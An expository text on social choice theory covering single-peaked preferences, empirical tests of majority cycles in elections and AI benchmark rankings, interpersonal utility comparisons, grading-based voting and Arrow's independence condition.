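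A looser definition of two-dimensional single-peakedness does no better. Under it, an alternative is between two others only if it lies between them on both axes. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* proves that this definition excludes no profile with up to four alternatives, or with up to sixteen if there are three axes. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* (2014) notes that strategic misreporting also becomes a problem again in several dimensions.

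Arranging the options along one dimension does not rule out majority cycles if the ends of that dimension meet. Suppose colleagues in different countries are choosing an hour for a daily call, and each likes an hour less the further it is around the clock from his favourite. *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* reports a proof by Dominik Peters and Martin Lackner that such preferences can produce any pattern of majority wins and losses, including every possible cycle.

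A realistic restriction can therefore fail to avoid Arrow's impossibility result. Assuming that people are selfish is at least as plausible in a market as assuming single-peaked preferences is in a committee, but it still allows the preference profiles that Arrow's proof uses. We should first check whether a proposed restriction excludes those profiles, because whether it is true of the people concerned matters only if it does. A shutdown guarantee that covers only some situations needs the same first check.

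An organiser might try to avoid that second question by accepting only single-peaked ballots. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* calls the merits of this debatable, because it forces voters with other preferences to misreport them. The ballots would then produce a consistent ranking, but not one based on what the voters want.

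## Checking whether real preferences fit the restricted domain

Black's theorem guarantees a consistent majority ranking only if voters' preferences are single-peaked. We can test this on ranked ballots by looking for an axis that fits them, or we can look directly for the cycles that single-peakedness should prevent. The two tests give surprisingly different results.

### How many voters fit one axis

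Sui, Francois-Nienaber and Boutilier, in *Multi-Dimensional Single-Peaked Consistency and Its Approximations*, used ballots from two Dublin constituencies in the 2002 Irish general election. Irish voters can rank as many candidates as they like, but the main analysis used only ballots that ranked every candidate. For each constituency, a computer search found the axis on which the most rankings were single-peaked. A second search looked for a good pair of axes under the looser two-dimensional definition.

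| | Dublin West | Dublin North |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 9 | 12 |
| Complete rankings | 3,800 | 3,662 |
| Rankings that fit the best single axis | 109 (2.9%) | 14 (0.4%) |
| Rankings that fit the best pair of axes found | 2,498 (65.7%) | 1,732 (47.3%) |
| The same, ignoring up to two candidates per ranking | 3,788 (99.7%) | 3,436 (93.8%) |

A single axis fits very few voters, but many more than it would by chance. With nine candidates, only 256 of the 362,880 possible rankings fit a given axis. If the 3,800 voters in Dublin West had ranked the candidates at random, even the best axis would almost certainly have fitted fewer than 20 of them. Some shared dimension probably influenced these ballots, but it was far from the only influence.

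Expecting complete rankings of nine candidates to be single-peaked is demanding, because a voter who knows three of the candidates well may order the other six carelessly. Researchers therefore also study *nearly single-peaked* profiles, which become single-peaked after a small change. One measure of that change is the number of voters, called mavericks, that have to be removed. Another is the number of candidates that have to be deleted from each voter's ranking. A third is the number of axes needed for every voter to fit at least one. *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (2012) motivates the third measure by supposing that each axis represents an issue and that voters differ over which issue matters most.

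The Dublin ballots are not nearly single-peaked by any of these measures. Making them single-peaked would require removing more than 97% of the voters in Dublin West and more than 99% in Dublin North. It would take at least 35 axes for every ballot in Dublin West to be single-peaked on at least one of them. Sui and colleagues found that even generous one-dimensional approximations covered only about half the voters in Dublin West and a quarter in Dublin North.

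Two dimensions fit much better, but Black's theorem doesn't extend to them, because two-dimensional preferences can produce cycles. The two-dimensional condition is also weak. In one example with five candidates, a pair of axes requires only that voters whose favourite is the first candidate prefer the second to the fifth, and that voters whose favourite is the fifth prefer the second to the first.

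Other data also rarely meet the restriction exactly. Boehmer and Schaar (2022), in *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, drew 500 samples from each of 12 sources, each with 15 candidates and 30 votes. Most of these "votes" are rankings from sources other than ballots, such as one week's ranking of boxers or the order in which cyclists finished a stage of the Tour de France. Only 79 of the 6,000 samples were single-peaked, and 77 of those came from the boxing rankings, where the votes are very similar. Making a typical sample single-peaked required removing about 23 of its 30 votes.

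Boehmer and Schaar also cite two earlier studies. Michel Regenwetter and colleagues found no sign of the standard restrictions in five-candidate elections for president of the American Psychological Association. Nicholas Mattei found that 0.03% of three- and four-candidate elections constructed from Netflix film ratings were single-peaked.

These percentages count whole profiles, and a profile fails if even one voter doesn't fit. A low percentage could therefore mean that most voters ignore the axis or that only a few do. The Dublin ballots are more informative because they show how many voters fit.

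The restriction is more plausible when there are few candidates with clear positions. *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* points out that in a race between a left-wing, a centrist and a right-wing candidate, the restriction only requires that nobody rank the centrist last.

### How often majorities cycle

If single-peakedness were the only thing preventing cycles, these results would lead us to expect many of them. Researchers usually look for cycles by checking whether an election has a *Condorcet winner*, a candidate who would beat every other candidate head to head. If there is none, and no two candidates tie, there must be a cycle among the leading candidates.

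*BallotRank* (Todd and Volić, 2026) reports a Condorcet winner in 536 of 538 American ranked-choice elections (99.6%) and 1,056 of 1,070 Scottish ones (98.7%), but in only 73.6% of 22,309 internet polls. Some of the polls without one may have had ties instead of cycles, particularly if few people voted.

One of the rare failures was Oakland's 2022 school director election. Head to head, Manigo would have beaten Hutchinson, Hutchinson would have beaten Resnick, and Resnick would have beaten Manigo. Hutchinson won under the ranked-choice rules, which eliminate the candidate with the fewest first choices and transfer those ballots to the voters' next choices. *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) calls it the first documented election in which voters could rank every candidate and there was no Condorcet winner.

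These counts don't show how often the whole majority ranking is transitive, as Arrow's social ordering condition requires, because a Condorcet winner can exist even when the candidates below the winner form a cycle. Cycles are also fairly uncommon even when preferences have no structure. If a large electorate ranked three candidates at random, there would be a Condorcet winner in about 91% of elections, or about 75% with five candidates. A few three-candidate elections without a cycle are therefore weak evidence of structure, but random rankings would have produced far more than the 16 failures found in more than 1,600 American and Scottish elections.

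### What happens just outside the domain

A single voter who deviates from the axis can be enough to produce a cycle, and the number of deviating voters doesn't determine whether there is one. Suppose 999 people vote on three alternatives and the axis is A, B, C, so only voters who rank B last deviate from it. If 499 voters rank the alternatives ABC, 499 rank them BCA and one ranks them CAB, then A beats B by 500 to 499, B beats C by 998 to 1, and C beats A by 500 to 499.

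This example depends on two pairwise votes being nearly tied. If A beats B and C beats A, anyone in both majorities must rank the alternatives CAB, with B last. If there are n voters and the margins of victory are p and q votes, the majorities contain (n + p)/2 and (n + q)/2 voters, so they share at least (p + q)/2. A cycle in this direction can therefore occur only if at least that many voters rank B last. With margins of 101 and 61 votes, for instance, at least 81 voters would have to rank B last. The same argument works for the reverse cycle.

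A more realistic case has 101 voters, of whom 45 rank the alternatives ABC, 40 rank them CBA and 16 rank them BCA. All three rankings fit the axis, and the majority ranking is B, C, A. Suppose some of the CBA voters turn against the centrist, B, and switch to CAB. Five switches leave the majority ranking unchanged. After six switches, or about 6% of the voters, A beats B by 51 to 50, while B still beats C and C still beats A, so the cycle returns.

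As many as a third of voters can deviate from the best-fitting axis without causing a majority cycle. Suppose 999 voters divide almost evenly among the six possible rankings, with 167 each for ABC, CBA and ACB and 166 each for BCA, BAC and CAB. Each alternative comes last for a third of the voters, so no axis fits more than two thirds of them, which is the worst possible fit with three alternatives. Majority voting still produces the ranking ACB.

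But a voter who ranks the alternatives ABC disagrees with a CBA voter about every pair, so their votes cancel out. ACB voters likewise cancel BCA voters, and BAC voters cancel CAB voters. After these cancellations, one ACB voter is left, so the majority ranking is A, C, B.

Cancellation explains much of why cycles are so rare in elections that violate the exact domain restrictions. Black's proof can be applied to the voters who remain after cancellation, whose preferences can be single-peaked even if those of the whole electorate are not. Sui and colleagues report that Regenwetter and colleagues used probabilistic versions of the usual restrictions to explain the same rarity. Weaker conditions are also easier to meet. Boehmer and Schaar found value restriction quite often in their samples, although single-peakedness was rare.

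Cycles are thus rare because of how preferences happen to be distributed. Their rarity is good evidence that majority voting will usually work in similar elections, but it doesn't provide the guarantee that Black's theorem would. The evidence also comes from elections that nobody designed to produce a cycle. A legislator who would lose the current vote has a reason to look for an amendment that creates one, and we can learn little from ordinary elections about how often he would succeed.

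### Three grounds for a restriction

One reason to assume that people's preferences fit a restriction is that they have fitted it in the past, but this supports a prediction about new voters only if they resemble the old ones. A second reason is that some choices, by their nature, give people a reason to rank the options in a particular way. A third is that an institution makes preferences fit the restriction, for instance by changing how people think about the choice.

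The second ground is strongest for quantities, since people usually prefer amounts closer to their ideal. *How Do People Evaluate Non-Ideal Budgets?* (2025) tested this by asking people to choose between pairs of budgets, one nearer to their ideal. When the budgets covered three topics, respondents chose the nearer one 94% of the time, and 66 of 87 did so every time. Fewer than half did so every time with four topics (13 of 30) or five (16 of 33), but respondents in both groups still chose the nearer budget about 90% of the time.

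The nature of the alternatives explains most of these choices, but it doesn't ensure that everyone conforms. The budgets also have several dimensions, so even perfect consistency would not rule out cycles. Even when the options have a natural order, people may not use it. During the Vietnam War, some Americans wanted either to escalate or to withdraw, and liked a limited war least. The options could be ordered by troop numbers, but these people judged them by whether they would end the war.

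David Miller made the best-known argument that an institution can produce single-peaked preferences. He argued in 1992 that people who have to justify their views to others in public discussion will discover which issues divide them. They can then arrange the options along that issue if there is only one, or vote on each issue separately if there are several.

In 2003 John Dryzek and Christian List broke this hypothesis into steps. Discussion would have to lead people to agree on the dimension at stake and on where each option lies along it. Each person would then have to rank the options by their distance from his own preferred position. Political theorists call this shared understanding of the issue *meta-agreement*, and people can reach it while still disagreeing about which option is best.

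List, Robert Luskin, James Fishkin and Iain McLean tested the idea in 2013 using deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, discusses the subject in small moderated groups, questions experts, and answers the questionnaire again. The researchers separately found the axis that fitted the most participants before and after the discussion, then compared the two shares. Overall, the share rose. It rose more on less prominent issues, where people had probably thought less beforehand, and among participants who seemed to have deliberated more effectively. Participants did not generally come to agree more about which option was best, so growing consensus alone does not explain the increase.

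Comparing opinions before and after the event can't separate the effect of discussion from the effects of everything else participants experience, such as reading the briefing materials. To isolate the effect of discussion, an earlier experiment in New Haven by Cynthia Farrar and colleagues had half the participants discuss airport expansion first and the other half discuss the sharing of tax revenue between towns first, and measured opinions when each group had discussed only one subject. Discussion had a much larger effect on opinions about revenue sharing, which was an obscure question, than on opinions about the airport, which was already a prominent local controversy. This is a problem for the hope that deliberation will prevent cycles, because groups most need stable decisions on prominent controversies.

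In theory, discussion can also make group preferences inconsistent. In 2021 Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy simulated groups whose members revise their rankings after hearing those of others. When members gave a lot of weight to their own initial opinions, discussion tended to create inconsistent group preferences rather than remove them, whether or not the members reached meta-agreement. The simulation can't show how often this happens in real groups.

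The evidence on deliberation therefore supports the modest claim that structured discussion moves some groups closer to a shared axis. As the example of the 101 voters showed, this is not always enough to prevent a cycle. If a rule relies on discussion, voters also need to hold that discussion under similar conditions before each vote.

### Rankings of AI systems

*Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) applies domain restrictions to benchmarks, the standard tests that developers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark can measure several things, such as accuracy and speed, and each measure ranks the systems separately, so the measures correspond to voters and the systems to alternatives.

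The main data came from HELM, a project that evaluates language models, and covered 22 models on a multiple-choice exam with 57 subjects. On formal logic, three measures produced exactly Condorcet's cycle:

| Measure | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Running time | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
| Output length | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

The study tested three restrictions. The first was single-peakedness. The second was *group separability*, which means that any set of models can be split into two groups so that every measure ranks one group entirely above the other, though measures may disagree about which group is better. The third was that any two measures disagree about at most one pair of models. All three guarantee a transitive majority ranking, but the first two do so only when the number of measures is odd.

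Single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and measures, or 41%. When all the measures concerned accuracy, it held in every subject for 411 of 415 combinations. But these measures differ only in how strictly they match a model's answer to the correct one, so their rankings were unlikely to diverge much. When a combination included speed or output length, the share fell to 33%. The 41% figure comes from breaking ties between scores alphabetically, and breaking them at random reduced it to 30% on average.

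The measures conflicted most when one accuracy measure was combined with both running time and output length. Only 40% of the individual profiles were then single-peaked, compared with 46% for random rankings of the same numbers of models by three measures. Yet the majority ranking was transitive in 81% of the profiles, so majority voting still usually gave a consistent ranking.

Gordienko and colleagues found the same gap in two collections of tests for older machine-learning methods, PMLB and OpenML. The table shows results for three measures on each benchmark:

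| Benchmark | At least one restriction holds | Majority ranking is transitive | One system beats all others |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 3,081 of 4,731 (65%) | 3,825 (81%) | 3,965 (84%) |
| PMLB | 17 of 63 (27%) | 51 (81%) | 60 (95%) |
| OpenML | 4 of 80 (5%) | 40 (50%) | 61 (76%) |

In 16% of the HELM cases, no system beats all the others, whereas only 0.4% of the American elections lacked a Condorcet winner. The HELM cases have three measures instead of thousands of voters, so opposing rankings have much less chance to cancel out.

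Unlike election organisers, benchmark designers can choose the voters, which in a benchmark are the measures. A designer who reports only accuracy measures will almost always get a single-peaked profile, but the ranking will ignore cost and speed. The restriction holds in that case because the designer has excluded the disagreement that made aggregation difficult.

Gordienko and colleagues advise designers to test the restrictions and, if all of them fail, to check whether the majority ranking is transitive anyway. Someone who already has all the rankings can run this check directly and doesn't need a restriction. Restrictions are most useful to people who must commit to a rule before they know the preferences, which is the situation that led Arrow to require an unrestricted domain. These people need a reason to expect the preferences to fit the restriction.

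## Adding information about how strongly people prefer

Suppose two friends slightly prefer a film to a concert, while a third has waited years to hear the singer. Majority voting picks the film. Any rule that uses only rankings must choose the same outcome as it would if all three cared equally, even if it only has to work for a small set of rankings. Another way to escape Arrow's theorem is to give the rule more information about each person.

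Arrow deliberately left out how strongly people prefer one option to another. He wrote that it "seems to make no sense" to add one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. He could grant that some preferences are stronger than others, but he thought nobody can say how strong one person's preference must be to outweigh someone else's opposite preference.

### Why economists stopped comparing people

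*The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) traces this view to the 1930s. Until then, many economists had followed Jeremy Bentham in judging policies by the population's total utility, which required them to compare one person's gain with another's loss. Lionel Robbins objected that such comparisons had no scientific basis, because "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". He was influenced by logical positivism, which dismissed untestable claims as meaningless.

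Economists who accepted the objection were left with the Pareto criterion, under which a change is an improvement if everyone gains from it. They couldn't use it to judge a tax on the rich that feeds the poor, or any other policy that makes someone worse off. Arrow looked for a way to judge such policies using rankings alone.

Arrow's restriction to rankings is not one of his five conditions, but his theorem depends on it, just as it depends on a finite population. The restriction is based on a theory about what we can know of other people's minds. Someone who rejects that theory has a reason to relax the restriction even if they aren't trying to avoid the impossibility.

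### Utilities and invariance

In his 1970 book *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, Amartya Sen let each person submit a *utility function*, which assigns a number to every alternative. A list of these functions, one per person, is a utility profile, and a *social welfare functional* is a rule that assigns a group ranking to every utility profile. Arrow's conditions carry over with little change. IIA now requires the group's ranking of x and y to depend only on the utilities that people assign to x and y.

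Some features of these numbers may reflect only the choice of scale. For example, 20 °C and 68 °F are the same temperature. Sen therefore added an *invariance condition*, which specifies when two utility profiles contain the same information and requires the rule to give such profiles the same group ranking. Under the strictest version, which is Arrow's framework, two profiles contain the same information whenever everyone's rankings are the same in both. A weaker invariance condition lets the rule use more of the information in the numbers.

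A utility scale is *cardinal* if its zero and unit are arbitrary but the ratios between differences are not. Temperature scales have the same property. A rise from 10 to 20 °C is twice as large as a rise from 20 to 25 °C, and this remains true in Fahrenheit. Likewise, on a cardinal utility scale, a person can prefer x to y twice as strongly as they prefer y to z.

### Why cardinal utility is not enough

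Arrow's rules don't use strength of preference, and adding it through cardinal utilities is not enough by itself to avoid his impossibility result. Sen proved that if utilities are cardinal but comparisons between people are meaningless, no social welfare functional meets Arrow's conditions when there are three or more alternatives (Theorem 8*2).

A small example shows what goes wrong with adding utilities:

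| | Utility of x | Utility of y |
|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Person 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Sum | 1 | 0.6 |

The sum favours x. If we double person 2's scale, his utilities become 0 and 1.2. Nothing measurable has changed, because each of his preferences is as strong as before relative to his others. But the sum now favours y by 1.2 to 1, so summing utilities violates the invariance condition.

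This rules out only one rule, but every other rule fails too. Suppose there are two utility profiles, and each person ranks x and y the same way in both. One person's utilities for x and y are 1 and 0 in the first profile and 7 and 3 in the second. Multiplying the first pair by 4 and adding 3 gives the second. We can do the same for everyone, using a different multiplier and constant for each person.

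By invariance, this rescaling leaves the group ranking of the first profile unchanged. The rescaled profile matches the second one on everyone's utilities for x and y, so by IIA the group must rank x and y the same way in both. The group's ranking of any pair therefore depends only on how people rank that pair, which is Arrow's original version of IIA, so his theorem applies.

*Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts 2006) gives an intuitive explanation. Without comparisons between people, the strength of someone's preference between x and y can be measured only against another of their own preferences. That comparison involves at least one more alternative, which IIA forbids the group to consider when ranking x and y. Sen's relaxation makes the information available, but IIA stops the rule from using it. Anyone who proposes to escape an impossibility by enriching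 the inputs should first check whether the remaining conditions allow the rule to use the added information.

One response is to put everyone on the same scale by assigning 0 to each person's worst alternative and 1 to their best. Suppose both people in the example place a third alternative, z, between x and y. Person 1's rescaled utilities are then 1 for x and 0 for y, and person 2's are the reverse, so the sums tie. If person 1 instead gives z a utility of −1, his original scale runs from −1 to 1, his rescaled utility for y rises to 0.5, and y wins by 1.5 to 1. The choice between x and y therefore depends on his opinion of z, which violates IIA. Methods that infer strength of preference from rankings, such as awarding points for each place, conflict with IIA for the same reason.

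### What comparisons between people make possible

If comparisons between people are meaningful, rules that meet all of Arrow's conditions do exist. Which rules depends on the kind of comparison. Consider two policies:

| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Sum | Worst off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy x | 36 | 0 | 36 | 0 |
| Policy y | 16 | 9 | 25 | 9 |

Suppose first that we can compare one person's gains with another's losses. Person 1 gains 20 from x, and person 2 loses 9. If we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number, or add a different constant to each person's utilities, the gain remains larger than the loss. The *utilitarian* rule, which ranks policies by the sum of utilities, therefore favours x under any of these changes.

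Suppose instead that we can compare only levels, so we know who is better off than whom but not by how much. We may then replace every utility with its square root, because this keeps all the levels in order. The sums become 6 for x and 7 for y, so the utilitarian rule now ranks y above x, which violates invariance. But the worst-off person still does better under y, with 3 instead of 0. The *maximin* rule, which ranks policies by the position of the worst off, can therefore be used when only levels are comparable. The philosopher John Rawls defended a similar principle, but he applied it to goods such as income and opportunities, not to utility.

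Maximin fails in turn if only gains and losses are comparable. Adding 20 to person 2's scale gives him 20 under x and 29 under y. Person 1 is now the worst off under y, with 16, so maximin switches to x.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects these results in its entry on social choice theory, together with one for a weaker kind of comparison:

| Meaningful comparisons | Changes of scale that must not affect the group ranking | A rule that meets Arrow's conditions |
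|---|---|---|
| Each person's own ranking | Any order-preserving change, different for each person | None |
| Each person's own differences | A different multiplier and constant for each person | None |
| Different people's gains and losses | The same multiplier for everyone, with different constants | Largest sum |
| Different people's levels | The same order-preserving change for everyone | Best outcome for the worst off |
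| Whether each person is above zero | Any order-preserving change that keeps zero fixed | Fewest people below zero |

The last rule resembles counting people below a poverty line. The encyclopedia's version breaks ties by following the preferences of one person chosen in advance. If no available policy leaves anyone below the line, all the policies tie and that person's preferences decide the outcome. He isn't a dictator in Arrow's sense, because he can be overruled in other utility profiles, but in a rich society the rule would be close to a dictatorship.

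The first kind of comparison largely determines which rule to use. Roberts reports a theorem by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers that if only gains and losses are comparable, every rule that meets Arrow's conditions ranks alternatives by a weighted sum of utilities, except perhaps when the sums tie. Treating everyone alike makes the weights equal. If only levels are comparable, a rule that treats everyone alike must rank alternatives by the utility of the person in one fixed position, such as the worst off, the second worst off or the best off. If the rule must also give people with lower utility at least as much weight as those with higher utility, it is maximin.

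These rules also have ethical problems. Sen points out that the utilitarian rule would give less income to a person whose disability keeps him from enjoying it much. Maximin has the opposite fault, since it would give up any benefit to everyone else for a tiny improvement to the worst off.

Even if both levels and differences of utility are comparable, a rule can't penalize inequality more heavily as inequality grows. In Roberts's example, a rule treats utilities of 10 and 10 as equally good as 8 and 14. Doubling every distance from 10 is an allowed change of scale, so the rule must also treat 10 and 10 as equally good as 6 and 18. A rule can penalize greater inequality more heavily only if zero utility also has a fixed meaning, such as a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it. Each further kind of comparison makes more rules available, but its use requires defending the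 claim that such comparisons are meaningful.

### Are the comparisons meaningful?

Assuming that people's utilities are comparable removes the impossibility, but that is not evidence that they are comparable. The argument for comparability has to come from what utility is supposed to measure.

Robbins's objection is strongest if utility means pleasure, because no one can feel another person's pleasure. If utility means getting what you want, we could treat everyone as equally well off when they get what they most want. But a person with expensive tastes would then have a claim to more resources, and someone who has learned to want very little would count as well off. Income, health and education are easier to compare, but they are at best part of what makes a life go well.

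Robbins also asked for more certainty than most decisions require. A doctor treats a broken leg before a sprained finger without being able to feel either patient's pain. People often make such comparisons by imagining themselves in another person's place, though two people who try it may reach different answers. Arrow discussed an example, a supposed English epitaph in which Martin Engelbrodde asks God for the mercy that he would show if he were God and God were Martin Engelbrodde.

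Rough comparisons between people's utilities can be enough to rank two options. In the first example, person 1 gains 1 from x and person 2 loses 0.6. If we know only that a unit of person 2's utility is worth at most 1.5 units of person 1's, the loss is at most 0.9 and x is still better. If a unit could be worth as much as 2, the loss could be 1.2, and we can't say which option is better. Sen studied this kind of partial comparability. Its drawback is that the group ranking may be incomplete.

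*Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) argues that a related positivist test, which it attributes to Paul Samuelson, left economists without an accepted language for richer information about utility. Roberts distinguishes meaningless comparisons from those that are meaningful but unavailable. A planner can try to estimate the second kind.

When person 2's utilities change from 0 and 0.6 to 0 and 1.2, he may have switched to a different scale or come to care twice as much, and Sen's invariance condition treats both cases the same way. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, object that Sen's framework can't represent the difference, and they propose one that records the scales explicitly. Their objection matters more to a planner who merely lacks the data to compare people than to someone who thinks such comparisons have no meaning and so sees no difference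 to record.

### Grades in place of utilities

Voters could provide more information than a ranking, without stating utilities, by grading each candidate as excellent, good, acceptable, poor or terrible. Someone who grades A good and B acceptable has the same ranking as someone who grades A good and B terrible, but their grades for B differ. Grades are ordered, but adding or averaging them is meaningless (Boyer-Kassem, 2026, *Theory Choice with Ordinal Grading*).

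The median grade is the middle one when all of a candidate's grades are listed in order. These three voters have the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, which form Condorcet's cycle:

| Voter | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Excellent | Good | Poor |
| 2 | Terrible | Excellent | Poor |
| 3 | Acceptable | Terrible | Good |
| Median | Acceptable | Good | Poor |

Ranking the candidates by median grade gives B, A, C. The method never produces a cycle, because each candidate has one median grade and the grades are ordered. If everyone grades x above y, x has the higher median, so Weak Pareto holds. IIA holds in a revised form, since the order of two candidates depends only on the grades those two receive. Each voter in the table disagrees with the group ranking about at least one pair, so none of them is a dictator.

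Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki developed this idea into a voting method called *majority judgment*, which uses more of the grades to separate candidates with the same median. They argue that a grade is a judgment of a candidate on his own, whereas satisfaction with a result depends on the alternatives. In the 2002 French presidential election, left-wing voters would have hated to see the conservative Jacques Chirac defeat the socialist Lionel Jospin, but they were delighted when Chirac defeated the far-right Jean-Marie Le Pen in the second round. They would probably have graded Chirac acceptable or poor against either opponent.

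Late in his life, Arrow came to think that having voters grade candidates was probably the best system, despite his concerns about manipulation. In The Center for Election Science's *Interview with Dr. Kenneth Arrow*, recorded in 2012, he described voters sorting candidates into three or four classes, from very good to bad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his remark that this possibility "is not included in my theorem".

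Grading can conflict with majority preference even when there is no cycle. If only A and B were standing in the example, B would still win on median grades, although voters 1 and 3 prefer A. *The Paradox of Grading Systems* describes the same conflict for average grades and shows that it can occur only with more than two grades. An advocate of grading can reply that two of the three voters consider B at least good, while only one thinks that of A. That reply is fair if all three voters mean the same thing by "good".

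### Misreporting

Asking people for more information also gives them more to misreport. In the first example, person 2 can change the result by reporting a utility of 1.2 instead of 0.6, and nobody can check whether the report is true. Even if the group limits reports to a scale from 0 to 10, a voter can still give 10 to the candidates he wants to help and 0 to their rivals.

A planner can avoid this problem by using data such as income or health instead of people's own reports. Comparisons between people are therefore easier to use when judging policies than when running elections.

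Elections need a different defence. Voters can generally gain by misreporting under rules based on rankings too, as the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows. Defenders of such rules reply that voters rarely know enough about each other to misreport well. In 1989 John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick showed that under some rules, it can also be too hard to compute how to misreport. These replies don't defend a rule that adds utilities, because voters can exaggerate without calculating anything.

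Keith Dowding and Martin van Hees argue that some strategic voting is harmless. Ralph Nader's supporters who voted for Al Gore in 2000, for example, were backing a compromise they really preferred to George W. Bush. This defence covers a voter who backs a compromise, but not one who exaggerates how strong his preferences are.

Median grading limits the damage from exaggeration. A voter whose grade for a candidate is already above the median can't help that candidate by raising the grade. But he may still be able to hurt a rival. If voter 1 in the table lowers B from good to terrible, B's median falls to terrible and A, his favourite, wins.

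### When graders mean different things

Grades also raise the problem of comparing people in a new form. Morreau, in *Grading in Groups*, gives the example of two job candidates, Jack and Jill, who each took two tests. Mr. Easy graded one and Ms. Measly the other. An employer sees only the letter grades:

| Grader | Jack | Jill |
|---|---|---|
| Mr. Easy | 63%, B | 89%, B |
| Ms. Measly | 88%, B | 64%, D |

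Jill's average score is 76.5% and Jack's is 75.5%, but Jack appears to be the better candidate because he has two Bs, while Jill has a B and a D. Mr. Easy gives a B for anything from 60% up to at least 89%, while Ms. Measly requires at least 85% for a B and gives a D for 64%. The employer can't discover the mistake without knowing both graders' thresholds.

Morreau calls a grading rule *sound* if, given what is known about the graders' thresholds, its ranking is certain to agree with the one that some chosen method produces from their underlying judgments. He proved in 2016 that if this method satisfies IIA and each grader could have any thresholds, no sound rule meets Arrow's conditions for three or more items.

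The proof relies on the fact that people with the same judgments can give different grades if their thresholds differ. Suppose one teacher gives three essays an A, a B and a C, and another gives them an A, a D and an F. Both teachers could have the same opinion of every essay, but the second could have higher standards for a B, a C and a D. If we know nothing about their thresholds, we can infer only how each teacher ranks the essays, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

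Shared and known thresholds can prevent this. Suppose two graders score items between 0 and 1, and both give an A from 0.8, a B from 0.6, a C from 0.4, a D from 0.2 and an F below that. If they award only As, Cs and Fs, an A and a C always average to a B, an A and an F to a C, and a C and an F to a D, whatever the exact scores. The employer can therefore use the letters alone to find the grade for each candidate's average score, and rank the candidates by it.

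Median grading meets the revised versions of Arrow's conditions whether or not people share thresholds. But without shared thresholds, the group ranking may not reflect what its members think, which was the reason for consulting them. Morreau compares this to Sen's theorem, where a lack of comparability between people also leaves only rankings. He adds that we may never be able to make utilities comparable, but committees often standardise their use of words. For example, medical panels that grade the quality of evidence use written protocols, and other panels discuss difficult cases before they start.

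A national electorate can't do this, because voters can't all attend training sessions, and correcting their ballots afterwards for differences in thresholds would be tampering. Morreau suggests that in a large electorate strict and lenient graders might cancel out, in which case variety would be an advantage. In the abstract of a talk at Stockholm University, he also reports a theorem that, under assumptions he considers realistic, groups using grades can reach correct decisions where ignorance and prejudice would lead majorities to wrong ones. Whether either argument applies to a particular election depends on how its voters use the grades, so an advocate of grading needs evidence about the voters and can't rely only on studying the voting rule.

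## Weakening independence of irrelevant alternatives

A ballot that ranks several candidates contains more information than IIA lets a voting rule use. Suppose one voter ranks x first and y second, while another ranks x first and y last. Both voters prefer x to y, so IIA requires the rule to treat their ballots alike when it compares x with y.

Under the *Borda count*, which Jean-Charles de Borda published in 1781, each voter ranks the m candidates and gives m points to their first choice, m − 1 to their second, and so on down to 1. The group then ranks the candidates by their total points. This rule satisfies all of Arrow's conditions except IIA, so anyone who defends it has to show that IIA is stronger than its purposes require.

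### How well the reasons support IIA

In 1973 Bengt Hansson argued that Arrow's story of the dead candidate confuses IIA with another condition. Arrow's own example of voting by points shows the difference. In that example, candidate x beats z on the original ballots, but the two tie if candidate y dies and officials recount without him.

If the officials instead keep the original totals and cross out y, x still wins, so the rule passes the test in Arrow's story. But it violates IIA, because the comparison between x and z still depends on where voters placed y. A recount removes that dependence, but then the death changes the result.

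*Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (Peitler and Schlag, 2024) separates two requirements that Arrow combined. The first is that the group's ranking of the available options must not depend on preferences about unavailable ones. The second, *menu independence*, is that removing an option must not change how the group ranks the rest. If a candidate dies after the vote, recounting the ballots without that candidate meets the first requirement, and crossing the candidate off the group's ranking meets the second. Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), as a condition on pairs of alternatives, follows only from both requirements together. Peitler and Schlag credit Amartya Sen with noticing in 1993 that Arrow had assumed menu independence without listing it.

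Arrow's appeal to observable preferences doesn't apply to candidates who are on the ballot, as Ralph Nader's candidacy showed. In 2003 Gerry Mackie objected that the word "irrelevant" obscures this limit, since it may describe an option nobody can choose but not a candidate who is running.

The argument from strategic voting is better. If a rule satisfies IIA and never penalises a candidate for gaining support, a voter can't help x against y by misreporting his opinion of z. Since only dictatorships are fully immune to misreporting, we can at most expect a weaker condition to exclude rules that make misreporting too easy or too rewarding.

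That leaves the prevention of spoilers, which is probably the strongest reason for IIA.

### Maskin's four elections

Maskin (2024), in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, accepts this reason but argues that IIA goes further than it requires. He begins with two elections loosely based on the 2016 Republican primaries:

| Share of voters | Election 1 | Election 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Trump, Kasich, Rubio | Trump, Kasich, Rubio |
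| 25% | Rubio, Kasich, Trump | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |
| 35% | Kasich, Trump, Rubio | Kasich, Trump, Rubio |

Under plurality voting, the candidate with the most first-place votes wins. Trump wins election 1 with 40%, although 60% of voters prefer Kasich to him. In election 2, Kasich wins with 60%. Rubio is a spoiler in election 1 because he takes first-place votes that would otherwise go to Kasich.

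Each voter ranks Kasich and Trump in the same order in both elections, so IIA requires the group to do the same. Any reasonable rule puts Kasich above Trump in election 2, so a reasonable rule that satisfies IIA must also put him above Trump in election 1.

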